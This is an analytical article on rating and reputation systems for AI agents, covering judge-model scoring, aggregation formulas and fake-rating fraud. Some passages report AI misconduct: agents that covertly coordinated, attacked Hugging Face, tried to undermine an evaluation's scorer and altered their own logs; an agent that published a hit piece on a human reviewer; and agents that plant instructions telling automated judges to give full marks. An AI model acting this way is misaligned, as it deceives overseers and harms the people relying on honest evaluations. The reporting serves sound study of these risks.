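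About 73% of the agents had an average score above 0.65, and 10% were below 0.35. The low-scoring agents were mostly not malicious. Their comments averaged 0.73 for good faith and 0.61 for staying on topic, but only 0.23 for quality of reasoning. The judge most often flagged them for low effort, an average of 1.2 times per agent over the three comments, and for self-promotion, 0.72 times.

An agent's average score had almost no correlation with Moltbook's own measures of approval. The correlation was 0.03 with upvotes and 0.02 with karma, the site's running measure of popularity. With 5,000 agents, the margin of error is about 0.03 in either direction. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores. The median karma was 117 for low-scoring agents and 116 for high-scoring ones.

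Chard and colleagues conclude that popularity on Moltbook carries almost no information about the trustworthiness that the judge observed. Their numbers support this conclusion but don't establish that the judge was right. Upvotes on a site for agents presumably come mostly from agents, so the study compared two kinds of peer rating and found that they disagreed. To decide between them, the researchers would need an outside measure, such as whether other agents that followed the advice got good results.

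The study also offers little evidence about which agents to hire. The judge had not worked with the agents it rated, and an agent that writes shallow comments may still be good at repairing code. The researchers did show that one model can rate thousands of agents against a common rubric and give reasons for its scores. A marketplace could rate finished jobs the same way, and those ratings would be easier to check against results.

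### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

A second judge, Claude Sonnet, rescored 3,306 of the comments to test the ratings. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.85. They agreed almost perfectly about very good and very bad comments, but near the middle of the scale their scores differed by an average of 0.23, almost a quarter of the range. Clients are also most likely to want advice on these middling cases.

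A correlation of 0.85 shows that the first judge wasn't scoring largely at random, but both judges could still be making the same mistake. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models may both overrate comments that are long, orderly and confident.

A simple model shows how much room this leaves for error. Suppose each judge's score depends on real quality, on a taste that both judges share, and on random error of its own, and that these three are unrelated. Let q be the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality and b the share that comes from the common taste, with the same values for both judges. Then

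correlation between the judges = q + b

correlation of either judge with real quality = √q

If the judges agree at 0.85 and have no shared taste, q is 0.85 and each judge's correlation with quality is about 0.92. If quality and shared taste contribute equally, that correlation falls to about 0.65. If the judges respond only to shared taste, the correlation is zero, even though they still agree at 0.85.

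Judges do make the same mistakes in practice. The four Amazon judges, for example, tended to get the same pairs of agents wrong. A better test is to give the judges work whose quality is already known.

### The argument that peer ratings will matter more

One argument for peer ratings is that users don't see all the agents that work for them. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain that the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the actions with very little human involvement, and that these actions can include coordinating with other agents. If a user's agent hires three others, she may rate her own agent, but she won't rate the other three because she doesn't know they exist. Any ratings of those three have to come from the agent that hired them.

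Peer ratings are also cheap. Chard and colleagues say that scoring a call with a small judge model adds a negligible amount to the cost of the call. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and makes 20 calls to other agents in each. If 2% of its users leave a rating and every call is scored, that would produce 20 user ratings and 20,000 peer ratings.

How soon this will matter depends on how much work agents pass to one another, and there is little evidence on that. Agents on Moltbook can exchange messages in large numbers, but this doesn't show that they hire one another. Krebs on Security does mention a reported case of cooperation there, in which one bot found a bug in the site's code and other agents wrote and installed a fix. The blockchain registries contain many agents, but most lacked a valid file with a contact address. The live collection that Chard and colleagues used to test Cairn's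 search had 933 ratings, or about four for each tool or data source, but none of agents.

The large number of peer ratings also exaggerates how much they reveal. Let σ² be the variance of the error in a single rating and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two ratings of the same agent. The variance of the error in an average of n ratings is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the average becomes more accurate with every rating. If ρ is even 0.1, the variance of the average never falls below a tenth of a single rating's, so averaging the 20,000 peer ratings would be no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones. Errors in user ratings are also correlated, because users all have the same incomplete view, but the problem is especially bad when one judge model gives all 20,000 ratings using one rubric. Using judges from several developers would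 help if the judges made different mistakes.

This objection is much weaker for latency, failed calls and token use, because the agent's software can measure them directly. Peer ratings will therefore probably matter first for choosing services that must be quick, cheap and dependable. To judge the quality of a legal summary or a holiday plan, a marketplace has more reason to keep asking users and to pay for occasional expert checks.

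### Bias towards other models' work

The bias may favour agents as a group. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback written by teaching assistants with feedback written by a language model. A language model used as a rater scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the model's feedback higher. It gave particularly low scores to the teaching assistants' guidance.

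The human raters may have had their own biases, so the comparison can't establish how good the feedback was. But it suggests a problem for marketplaces where people and agents compete for the same jobs, because ratings from agents could steer work away from people whom human clients would prefer. This resembles the self-preference that Bodhwani and colleagues suspected in Amazon's judges, except that here a person is at a disadvantage.

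Agents also differ in how strictly they score. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents scored one another's answers, and those that received higher scores tended to give lower ones, with a correlation of −0.685. Because there were only 12 agents, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.90 to −0.18. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that stricter judges are more accurate or that the pattern would hold among other agents.

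Arithmetic may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose all 12 agents judge perfectly, and the best one deserves a 9 while the other 11 deserve a 6. The best agent would give an average score of 6, because it scores only the others. Each of the others would give an average of about 6.3, because it also scores the best agent. The best agent would therefore look stricter even though all the agents apply the same standard.

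An agent's average rating depends on which peers happened to rate it. A score of 0.7 is low from an agent that usually gives 0.9 but high from one that usually gives 0.5. A shared rubric like Cairn's should reduce such differences, but a marketplace would still need to track each rater's scoring habits.

### Influence from other agents

Agents that work together may also influence one another's judgement. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) studies what happens when a judge sees the discussion that led to an answer. For example, an agent may claim that swallowed gum stays in the body forever because its peers have just said so. A judge who reads the discussion will then see several agents agreeing on a false claim.

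The study used six judges, three benchmarks, and four open-weight models as agents. Each judge scored the same final answer twice, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the other agents' messages. The messages affected both the agents' answers and the judges' scores.

This makes it hard to decide how much a peer rater should see. The discussion may help the rater understand an answer, much as access to the tool calls seemed to help one of the Amazon judges. A marketplace could give the rater the commands and their results but leave out what the other agents thought of them. It could also repeat the researchers' test on a sample of jobs, scoring each one with and without the discussion, to see how easily its own rater is swayed.

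Cairn could create a similar problem because an agent reads a service's reputation before using it. If the agent then writes the rating itself, an existing good score may lead it to rate a bad result more leniently. The automatic hook avoids some of this bias, as long as the judge receives only the call and the excerpt of the result.

### Instructions hidden in the work

Judge models often rate text, which can contain instructions. An agent could end its report by telling any automated reviewer to award full marks. Chard and colleagues cite earlier research in which short phrases of this kind influenced judge models.

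Under the rubric, an agent that tries to instruct the reader risks the lowest possible score, 0.0, if the judge detects the attempt. On Moltbook, the judge flagged 18 attempts, or about one in every 830 ratings. The true number could be higher, because an attempt that fooled the judge would have received a good score.

The rule could also penalise agents that did nothing wrong. A security agent that warns its client about a malicious web page may quote the instruction it found there, and a small judge model that is given only an excerpt might misclassify the quotation as an attack. A second judge, given the whole report, could review every 0.0 before it counts. This would add little work if such scores are as rare as they were on Moltbook.

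### Favours and retaliation

If two agents trade regularly and each can see how the other rated it, both operators gain from exchanging good ratings, and neither has to pay. They don't need an explicit agreement, because an operator could instruct its agent to favour suppliers that rate it well.

Agents have a clear incentive to trade good ratings, but how often current agents do so is an open question. A marketplace can weaken the incentive by publishing the two ratings only after both agents have submitted them. This works for a single transaction, but agents that deal with each other every day will still learn who rates them generously. In Cairn's simulations, pooled ratings were reliable only while most raters were honest.

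An honest rater may also have to worry about revenge. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a reviewer for a widely used Python library describes rejecting code an AI agent submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on the reviewer, apparently to shame them into accepting the code. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment.

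This is a single case with a human target, and the operator's instructions may have encouraged the agent's behaviour. But the same thing could happen to an operator whose agent leaves a bad rating, especially as an agent can write a hundred hostile reviews as easily as one. Hiding the rater's name would give some protection but make it harder for other agents to judge whether the rating is genuine.

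### Silence about misconduct

A bad rating indicates poor work. Rule-breaking by a peer is more serious, and there is reason to doubt that an agent that discovers it will report it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Platformer, most of the attackers wanted to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked so they could undermine it.

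The agents were in the best position to know what the others were doing, but METR found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering telling a human, and none of those agents went ahead. METR searched with an automated classifier, which could have missed some cases, but the number is still strikingly low for a group of that size.

The agents also repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their own actions. A log is often a rater's main evidence, so even an honest rater will rate something that never happened if the log was altered. A log is safer when it is kept by the client's software, as with Cairn's hook, or by the platform on which both agents run.

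Models have been much more willing to report people. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes an experiment in which Simon Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an obvious way to report it, a tool for sending email. He found that "they pretty much all will" inform the authorities. The agents in July, however, were pursuing the same goal as the peers they would have had to report, and many would have been reporting themselves.

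Any of these differences could explain why one group spoke up and the other kept quiet. The models were also from different generations. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same model the same evidence and changing only whether the culprit was a person or another agent. A second version could vary whether the model had taken part.

Part of the problem may be that agents have nowhere to send a report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed a system for people, and agents that deal with other agents, to report incidents. In September 2026, two hotlines opened for agents that suspect another agent of misbehaving, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). The hotlines give agents a place to report, but they can't help if an agent doesn't decide to contact them.

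Some agents contact people on their own initiative. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two such emails, which he called "vaguely coherent". One sender identified itself as an autonomous Claude instance with $4.75 in its wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The recipient of an email like that has to work out whether it is a real warning or a way to raise money.

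A hotline would face the same difficulty with every report, and a false accusation would be an easy way to damage a competitor. A reputation system should therefore store each report as an unconfirmed allegation, together with its supporting logs, and change the agent's score only after someone has investigated. If the allegation is serious, the platform can suspend the agent's access to payments or private data in the meantime.

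Operators can also avoid relying on an agent's willingness to report its peers. Cairn's hook rates a call whether or not the agent would have chosen to, and a similar program could pass suspicious exchanges to a separate monitor. The monitor would need access to the original transcripts. Platformer notes that the agents in the July evaluation worked hard to deceive an automated scorer that did not process the transcripts.

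## How ratings are combined into a score

A reputation system combines user and peer ratings into a score that clients can use to compare agents. The choice of formula can change which of two agents ranks higher, even if every rating is honest.

### The mean and the median

The simplest score is the mean, or average, of the ratings. ERC-8004's feedback registry, for instance, reports a plain mean. But one absurd record can ruin a mean. Suppose five agents report that a search service took 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 seconds to answer. The mean is 2.8 seconds, and the median, the middle value when the records are in order, is 3. If a sixth agent then reports a million seconds, the mean rises to almost 167,000 seconds, while the median is still 3.

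Statisticians compare the mean and the median by their breakdown point, the smallest share of records that someone must corrupt to push an estimate as far as they like. Corrupting one record is enough for a mean, however many honest records there are. For a median it takes about half the records, because until then the middle value lies within the range of the honest ones.

Most ratings have a fixed scale, which limits the damage an attacker can do. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing one rating among n moves the mean by at most 1/n. An attacker would have to replace 45 of every 100 ratings with zeros to lower an agent's mean from 0.9 to below 0.5, which is almost as hard as controlling the median. But replacing just 10 of every 100 lowers the mean by 0.09, and the means of competing agents often differ by less than that.

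Because the median is stable, it can hide frequent failures. An agent that does four of every five jobs perfectly and ruins the fifth has a median rating of 1.0, the same as an agent that never fails. With thumbs up and down, the median is just the majority rating. It would also have been useless on the labour platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, where almost every freelancer would eventually have had a median of five.

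The trimmed mean is a compromise that leaves out, for example, the highest and lowest 10% of records. Its breakdown point is then about 10%, but it can also leave out the one job in ten that went badly wrong. Medians and trimmed means therefore suit measurements such as response times better than they suit ratings, where the rare bad result may be what the client most needs to know about.

### The beta score

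Neither the mean nor the median accounts for the amount of evidence, so an agent with one perfect rating scores 1.0 under either. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) derives a score from probability theory that does.

Suppose an agent has a fixed but unknown chance p of satisfying a client, and that before anyone has rated it, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The agent then does r jobs well and s jobs badly. For a given p, the probability of that record is proportional to p^r · (1 − p)^s. Because every value of p was equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule makes the same expression the measure of how plausible each value is now. This is a beta distribution with parameters a = r + 1 and b = s + 1. The score is its mean, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

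∫ p · p^r (1 − p)^s dp / ∫ p^r (1 − p)^s dp = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2) = a / (a + b)

The formula in effect adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to the record. An agent with no record gets 0.5, and an agent with a single good job gets 0.67. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 0.8, compared with a plain share of good outcomes of 0.875. This pull towards a neutral value when there is little evidence is called *shrinkage*.

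Clients are often only partly satisfied, so the method also accepts fractional ratings. A rating of 0.7 adds 0.7 to a and 0.3 to b. A job can carry extra weight, for example in proportion to its price, so that a hundred trivial jobs don't outweigh a large one. The operator combines the records of several raters by adding them up.

Combining fractional ratings loses some information, however. An agent with ten ratings of 0.5 gets the same a and b as an agent with five perfect ratings and five zeros. A client who would accept mediocre work but not a complete failure needs to tell these two agents apart, and can't do so from the score.

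### A worked example with Cairn's formula

Cairn also starts from a = b = 1, but it shrinks the result a second time. If n is the total weight of the ratings, its formula is

mean m = a / (a + b)

confidence c = n / (n + 3)

score = c · m + (1 − c) / 2

When an agent has few ratings, c is small and the score stays close to 0.5. The table compares agent P, which has 9 ratings averaging 0.95, with agent Q, which has 200 averaging 0.88. All the ratings are recent and have full weight.

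| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.950 | 0.880 |
| a and b | 9.55 and 1.45 | 177 and 25 |
| m | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| c | 0.750 | 0.985 |
| Score | 0.776 | 0.871 |

Q has a higher score than P, even though P has the higher plain mean. The starting values alone put Q ahead by less than 0.01, and the second shrinkage widens its lead to almost 0.1.

Whether this reversal is right depends on the neutral value. Starting at 0.5 makes sense if nothing is known about agents in general. But if the average agent in a marketplace gets 0.9, and the two imaginary jobs are also rated 0.9, P's beta mean becomes 0.941 and Q's 0.880, so P keeps its lead. P's nine ratings of 0.95 are then consistent with a fairly ordinary agent, while Q's 200 ratings put it slightly below average. An operator that knows the usual rating would predict better by shrinking towards it, but every newcomer would then start with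 0.9, which would help anyone who wants to abandon a bad name. Cairn's 0.5 is better understood as caution towards newcomers than as a forecast of their performance.

The formula also limits how much one rater can change a score. One rating of zero lowers an unrated agent's score from 0.5 to 0.458, P's from 0.776 to 0.728 and Q's from 0.871 to 0.866. In the Moltbook study, where each agent had three ratings at half weight, no score could be more than about 0.07 from the midpoint.

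Chard and colleagues checked the scores in a simulation, using a constant of 5 instead of 3. For agents that gave correct answers only some of the time, the final score differed from the true success rate by an average of 0.017. Shrinkage that small requires many ratings, which simulated agents can easily supply, but it is less clear that a real agent would collect enough.

### How fast old ratings should fade

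Old ratings may describe a model or prompt that the operator has since replaced. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Their method multiplies the old totals by this factor before adding each new rating. At 0.9, the whole history never counts for more than ten new ratings, and at 0 only the latest rating counts. Old ratings don't fade while the agent is idle, because the method applies the factor only when a new rating arrives.

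Cairn halves the weight of the evidence behind a score every three days, which moves a and b back towards 1. If nobody rates P for six days, its 9 ratings weigh as much as 2.25 and its score falls from 0.776 to about 0.60. Q's score falls only to 0.845 in the same time. But after 30 days without ratings, Q's 200 ratings weigh as much as a fifth of one rating, and its score is 0.502, almost the same as that of an agent nobody has ever used.

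A three-day half-life is reasonable for a busy web service that can break overnight and gets new ratings all day, but it suits a rarely used agent badly. Suppose an agent that audits contracts gets one perfect rating a week. Even immediately after a new rating, its evidence never weighs more than 1.25 ratings, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives. Its confidence therefore peaks at 0.29 and its score at 0.56. When an agent asks for recommendations, Cairn by default omits anything with a confidence below 0.3, so it would never recommend this auditor. With a 30-day half-life, the auditor's confidence would peak at 0.69 and its score at 0.77.

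Bad scores also fade with time. In Cairn's simulation, some agents worked well at first and then began to fail. Once their scores had dropped, other agents mostly avoided them, so the evidence against them aged and they gradually became candidates again. Each time, they got new jobs and failed another client before their scores dropped again.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), which proposes how agents could jointly maintain a knowledge base, uses a gentler method. It reduces a and b in the same proportion, so the mean stays the same and only the weight of evidence shrinks. At Cairn's half-life, P would keep its mean of 0.868 after six idle days, but a + b would fall from 11 to 2.75. A single rating of zero would then cut the mean to 0.64, compared with 0.80 if the earlier ratings were fresh.

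This seems the better choice for agents that work rarely, because an idle month is no evidence that an agent has become mediocre. It requires clients to look at the confidence as well as the mean. A marketplace that records which version of an agent did each job could rely less on the calendar and discount old ratings when the version changes.

Clients also need to know when a score was calculated. Cairn saves the faded values only when a new rating arrives, so an agent reading a saved copy sees no change for days and then a sudden drop. Chard and colleagues advise reading the score again before acting on it.

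### Comparing agents in pairs

Differences in how strictly raters score can distort all of these formulas. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because raters only choose which of two agents did better. A rater who would score the two agents 0.4 and 0.5 and a rater who would score them 0.8 and 0.9 both choose the second agent.

The standard way to turn such results into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent a strength, and the probability that agent i beats agent j is

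strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

Suppose a client gives agents A and B the same 30 tasks and prefers A's work on 20 of them. Another client compares B with C on 32 tasks and prefers B's work on 24. Strengths of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit both results, since 6/(6+3) equals 20/30 and 3/(3+1) equals 24/32. The model then predicts that A would beat C 6 times out of 7, or 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. With more pairs, no set of strengths is likely to fit every result exactly, so a program computes the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

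The prediction about A and C is reliable only if a single strength describes each agent. If the first client's tasks were debugging and the second's were translation, A's lead over B would be weak evidence of how A compares with C. Chains of comparisons must also link all the agents. An agent that has won every comparison has no finite strength estimate, so small samples need shrinkage here as well.

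The method has two practical drawbacks. Someone must pay for the same job twice. The strengths are also only relative, so the best of three poor agents still comes first. A client who needs an agent to succeed at least 95% of the time therefore can't use a Bradley-Terry ranking, however accurate, to determine whether it does.

### Weighting raters by their own standing

Another response to unreliable raters is to give more weight to the reliable ones. Jøsang and Ismail let each client do this from its own experience. Say a client has had g good and h bad experiences of a rater's advice, and the rater reports r good and s bad jobs by some agent. The client counts the r good jobs as

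2gr / ((h + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2g)

and counts the bad ones in the same way, with s in place of the first r. Suppose a rater reports eight good jobs and no bad ones. If the client has had 18 good experiences of the rater and no bad ones, the eight jobs count as 5.1. With two good experiences they count as 1.3, and with none they count as nothing. The formula has a ceiling, too. If the rater with two good experiences behind it reported a thousand good jobs, they would still count as fewer than two.

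A client that has never dealt with any of the raters gets no help from this. EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, instead works out one standing for each agent that everybody can use. Each agent divides a total of 1 among the agents it has had good dealings with, and what it gives counts in proportion to its own standing. Here is an invented case with three agents:

| | To A | To B | To C |
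|---|---|---|---|
| A gives | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B gives | 0.4 | – | 0.6 |
| C gives | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Total received | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each agent starts with a standing of one-third. Multiplying each row by the giver's standing and adding up the columns gives A 0.47, B 0.27 and C 0.27. These become the new standings, and a second round gives A 0.37, B 0.37 and C 0.25. After more rounds the values settle at 0.40, 0.32 and 0.27. B and C received the same total trust, but B ends up ahead because all of its trust came from A, the agent with the highest standing.

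Practical versions also reserve a small share of the total score in every round for a fixed list of agents, often ones an administrator vouches for. This guarantees that the scores converge and makes it harder for a closed group to keep the whole score for itself.

EigenTrust sets negative balances to zero, so it treats a known cheat the same as a stranger. It also assumes that an agent whose work others like is a good judge of other agents' work, which is a separate skill. And agents don't usually rate their human users, so those users earn no trust in the network and their ratings would need some other source of weight.

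### Deliberative Curation

Johnson's system combines the beta score with EigenTrust. Agents propose entries for a shared knowledge base and other agents vote on them. A reviewer's beta score rises when its vote agrees with the final decision and falls when it doesn't. Its voting weight is then

γ · beta score + (1 − γ) · EigenTrust standing

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses, and upper and lower limits apply to the result.

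The two terms in this sum are on different scales. Beta scores run from 0 to 1, while EigenTrust standings add up to 1 across all agents, so with 100 agents the average standing is 0.01. If γ is one-half, a typical difference between two beta scores will far outweigh any ordinary difference in standing. Unless the operator rescales the standings first, they will have very little effect on the combined score.

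Johnson tested the system in a simulation with 100 agents and 1,000 entries, half of which were good. Some agents voted honestly, and others approved everything, copied the most reputable voter, malfunctioned or tried to manipulate the result. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents were honest, compared with 25% in the hard one. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

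| | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full system without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full system without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Weighting the voters by reputation added 3.2 points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 in the hard one. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted added more, 8.2 and 8.6 points, and takes almost no effort for anyone who collects peer ratings. But the size of this gain depends on the design of the simulation, in which a tenth of the agents copied the most reputable voter whenever they could see its vote. Discussion before the vote made no measurable difference, though the simulation represented it only as a small gain in accuracy.

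The experiment removed reputation as a whole, so it can't show whether EigenTrust added anything to the beta score. Johnson also acknowledges a circular problem that the experiment leaves open. Reviewers earn standing by agreeing with the weighted majority, so a reviewer who is right when everyone else is wrong loses standing. This method separates honest agents from dishonest ones only if the honest ones already carry most of the weight.

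A second test used real people's ratings. On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes help. Johnson replayed 1,670 notes with about 202,000 ratings and compared the outcomes with X's own decisions. A simple majority agreed with X on 99.1% of notes and the reputation system on 98.9%. The reputation system agreed with X more often than the majority did on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%), but less often on notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%).

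The evidence that reputation weights help mainly when there are few ratings is weak. The group with the fewest ratings had only 198 notes, so the 1.5-point advantage comes from about three of them. Agreement with X also doesn't guarantee that a result is right. The pattern would still make sense, because a crowd's random errors cancel out on their own when there are many ratings.

### MiniRep

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several scoring methods. Ten agents answer the same question, and a program combines their answers, giving more influence to agents with a better record. Up to three of the ten are malicious. Some submit the same wrong answer together, some alter one step of a correct solution, and some behave well for 30 tasks before they attack. Every method uses the same stored answers, so the differences in results come from how each method combines them.

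The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on 100 competition mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks. The figures for performance under attack are averages over 112 combinations of attack, mix of agents and choice of malicious agents.

| Method | Maths, no attack | Maths, attack | Code, no attack | Code, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 |
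| Running average of quality | 54.8 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| Beta score | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| EigenTrust | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| TrueSkill | 51.8 | 48.6 | 77.5 | 71.0 |
| Babylon | 54.3 | 52.5 | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

TrueSkill, which comes from online games, is related to pairwise comparison. It ranks the agents after every task and keeps an estimate of each one's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. An agent's score is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a newcomer starts at the bottom, whereas Cairn would put it in the middle. Babylon, an open-source project, adds up several measures.

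When no agent was malicious, equal votes beat every older reputation method on both sets of tasks. Under attack, equal votes lost 15 points in mathematics and almost 28 in programming, while the beta score lost about 1 and 3. A record of past work therefore helped mainly against malicious agents. The beta score did about as well as a running average.

The EigenTrust row is not a fair test of EigenTrust, because the agents in this experiment did not rate one another. Zhang and colleagues instead used the same quality estimates, from a small verifier model, as every agent's ratings. All the raters therefore agreed, so their standing could make no difference. The row tests only a different way of converting quality into weights, which worked well for code and badly for mathematics.

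MiniRep has a large lead in mathematics, but most of it may not come from a better reputation formula. MiniRep also checks the current answers before combining them, and it reduces the influence of agents whose answers look wrong or suspicious, whatever their record. The older methods use the verifier's estimate only afterwards, to update the record. When a score depends only on history, an agent with an excellent record keeps its influence for a while after it starts to attack. Checking the current answers avoids that delay.

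Two details of MiniRep's own reputation formula are worth copying. Its measure of recent quality falls quickly after poor work and recovers slowly. The formula also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so three equally weighted copies count as 1.11 agents, not 3. This directly addresses the problem of shared errors among peer raters, provided the operator knows which agents share a model.

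Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep under some favourable conditions. Its detector can flag at most 30% of the agents, which matches the largest share that could be malicious, but the operator of a real marketplace wouldn't know that share. The 112 combinations reuse the same 100 tasks, so they are far from 112 independent tests. In programming, MiniRep led EigenTrust by only 0.2 points. When all ten agents ran on weak models, the beta score did slightly better than MiniRep in mathematics, at 36.0% against 35.7%.

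### Joining user and peer ratings

User and peer ratings often use different scales, and converting them to a common range doesn't make them comparable. Suppose a satisfied customer would give four stars out of five on one site and a thumbs-up on another. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 turns the four stars into 0.75 and the thumbs-up into 1.0, so the same opinion yields two different numbers. A rating from a written rubric like Cairn's may have yet another meaning. An operator can link two scales by having raters judge the same sample of jobs on both, or by converting each rating to its rank among the ratings on that scale. Without such a link, an average of the two depends mostly on how many ratings came from each.

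Even when users and peers rate on the same scale, averaging all the ratings together can hide the opinion of the smaller group. If an agent has 20 user ratings averaging 0.4 and 20,000 peer ratings averaging 0.95, the overall mean is 0.949, even though its users are dissatisfied. The operator should therefore average each group separately before deciding whether to combine the results.

The usual way to combine user and peer ratings is a weighted sum, such as half the user score plus half the peer score. If agent X has 0.9 from users and 0.5 from peers, and agent Y has 0.7 from both, equal weights give each a total of 0.7. A traveller who wants a pleasant assistant should probably choose X, and a company that wants a dependable supplier for its own agents should choose Y, but neither can tell this from the total.

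Babylon's weighted sum can rank an experienced agent above a newcomer that does better work. The score, out of 100, gives 40% of the weight to each of two groups of quality measures and 20% to activity, which earns two points per task up to 100. A newcomer with 5 tasks and 80 in both quality groups scores 66, while a veteran with 50 tasks and 60 in both groups scores 68. Experience is a reason to be more confident in a score, as in Cairn's formula, but in Babylon's it compensates for lower quality.

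The same objection applies to averaging different qualities. A fast agent that ignores its permissions could get the same average as a slow one that respects them, even though speed doesn't make up for harm such as a deleted backup. Separate scores for speed, usefulness and staying within authority avoid this problem. Cairn lets callers rank services by any one of its separate scores, though it also publishes an overall score.

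Combining user and peer ratings makes more sense when they measure the same quality, and each rating can then be weighted by how much of that quality the rater could observe. Cairn's evidence weight is too coarse for this because it applies to the whole rating. A peer's rating of a hotel-search agent should count heavily for reliability but very little for whether the hotel suited the traveller.

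An operator can set these weights by having experts check a sample of jobs and measuring how far each group's ratings are from the experts'. If the errors are random and independent, the most accurate combination weights each group by 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose users' ratings of reliability are typically off by 0.3 and peers' by 0.1. The variances are 0.09 and 0.01, so the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.1 for users and 0.9 for peers. An agent that users rate 0.9 for reliability and peers rate 0.6 would score 0.63, compared with 0.75 under a plain average.

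Giving some raters less weight works only for random errors. If users always rate reliability too high because they never see the failed calls, giving them less weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The operator would have to subtract the amount by which users usually overrate reliability first, or leave users out of the reliability score.

Using ratings from both users and peers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Jøsang and Ismail's rule for adding up records assumes the records are independent, but a user's and a peer's ratings of the same job are not independent evidence of how the agent usually works. If a user and a peer had each rated all nine of P's jobs at the same average of 0.95, Cairn's formula would count 18 ratings and raise P's score from 0.776 to 0.847, even though P had done only nine jobs. An operator can prevent this by combining the ratings for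 each job into one rating before computing the score.

Each separate score has less evidence behind it. If only three of P's nine ratings mention whether it stayed within its permissions, and all three are perfect, its score for that quality is 0.65. The score is this low because three jobs are very little evidence that an agent will respect its limits on the fourth, though a client may find it disappointing for an agent with no known faults.

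## How ratings are faked, and what the defences achieve

No formula for combining ratings can establish whether the clients who supposedly gave them exist. An operator can raise an agent's score by improving the agent, but writing fake ratings is often easier.

The most direct fraud is self-praise. An operator opens, say, fifty accounts, presents them as independent clients and has each one praise the agent. Security researchers call these accounts *Sybil identities*. Slander is giving false bad ratings, usually to a competitor. In collusion, separate parties praise one another and may also give bad ratings to everyone outside the group.

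An agent can also do good work until it has a strong record and then start to cheat, which Chard and colleagues call camouflage. Removing fake accounts does nothing against this, because the agent's good ratings can come from real clients and accurately describe its earlier work.

Sybil identities also make slander and collusion easier, because one person can pose as many people. How much easier depends on who may submit a rating.

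### Who may rate an agent under ERC-8004

Almost anyone can rate an agent in ERC-8004's reputation registry, which has been live on Ethereum since January 2026. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), each feedback record contains the agent's ID number, the rater's wallet address, a running count of that wallet's ratings of the agent, a numerical value, two free-text tags such as "quality" or "cost", and the service's address. The record can also link to a longer report and include a hash, a short fingerprint that can be used to check whether the report has since been changed.

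Any wallet may submit feedback except those of the agent's owner and approved operators. The rater needs no deposit or previous dealings with the agent, and the wallet can be any age. Only the wallet that submitted a rating can revoke it, and the revoked record stays visible.

The August 2025 draft on Ethereum's standards site required raters to register as agents themselves, and an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to rate it afterwards. The client then published the rating in its own file, outside the blockchain. A later Ethereum draft let any wallet give a score from 0 to 100, but still required a signed authorisation from the rated agent, with an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings. The deployed version does not require this authorisation. In Quicknode's (2026) sample code, the rater supplies eight fields, none of which is a signature from the agent.

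Authorisation would have stopped strangers from slandering an agent, but an operator could still have authorised its own Sybil identities or refused to authorise a client it meant to cheat. The later draft said that the rule "only partially mitigates spam", and a contributor to Ethereum's discussion forum asked the designers to drop it because it discouraged feedback without improving it. Dropping the rule allowed cheated clients to complain, but it also allowed competitors to post false feedback.

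Some of the resulting records contain no information about the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that on 6 February an agent on Ethereum received 100 for "privacy", with a comment that audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence. Quicknode reports that a different agent on Base, another blockchain, had received the same score, tag and comment a day earlier. It also reproduces a more informative record from June, in which a rater gave an agent 83 for "accuracy" and reported reviewing its declared role and registration and confirming that it responded. None of those checks tests whether the agent's answers are accurate.

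### What the registries held by May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026) examined all 155,300 feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May.

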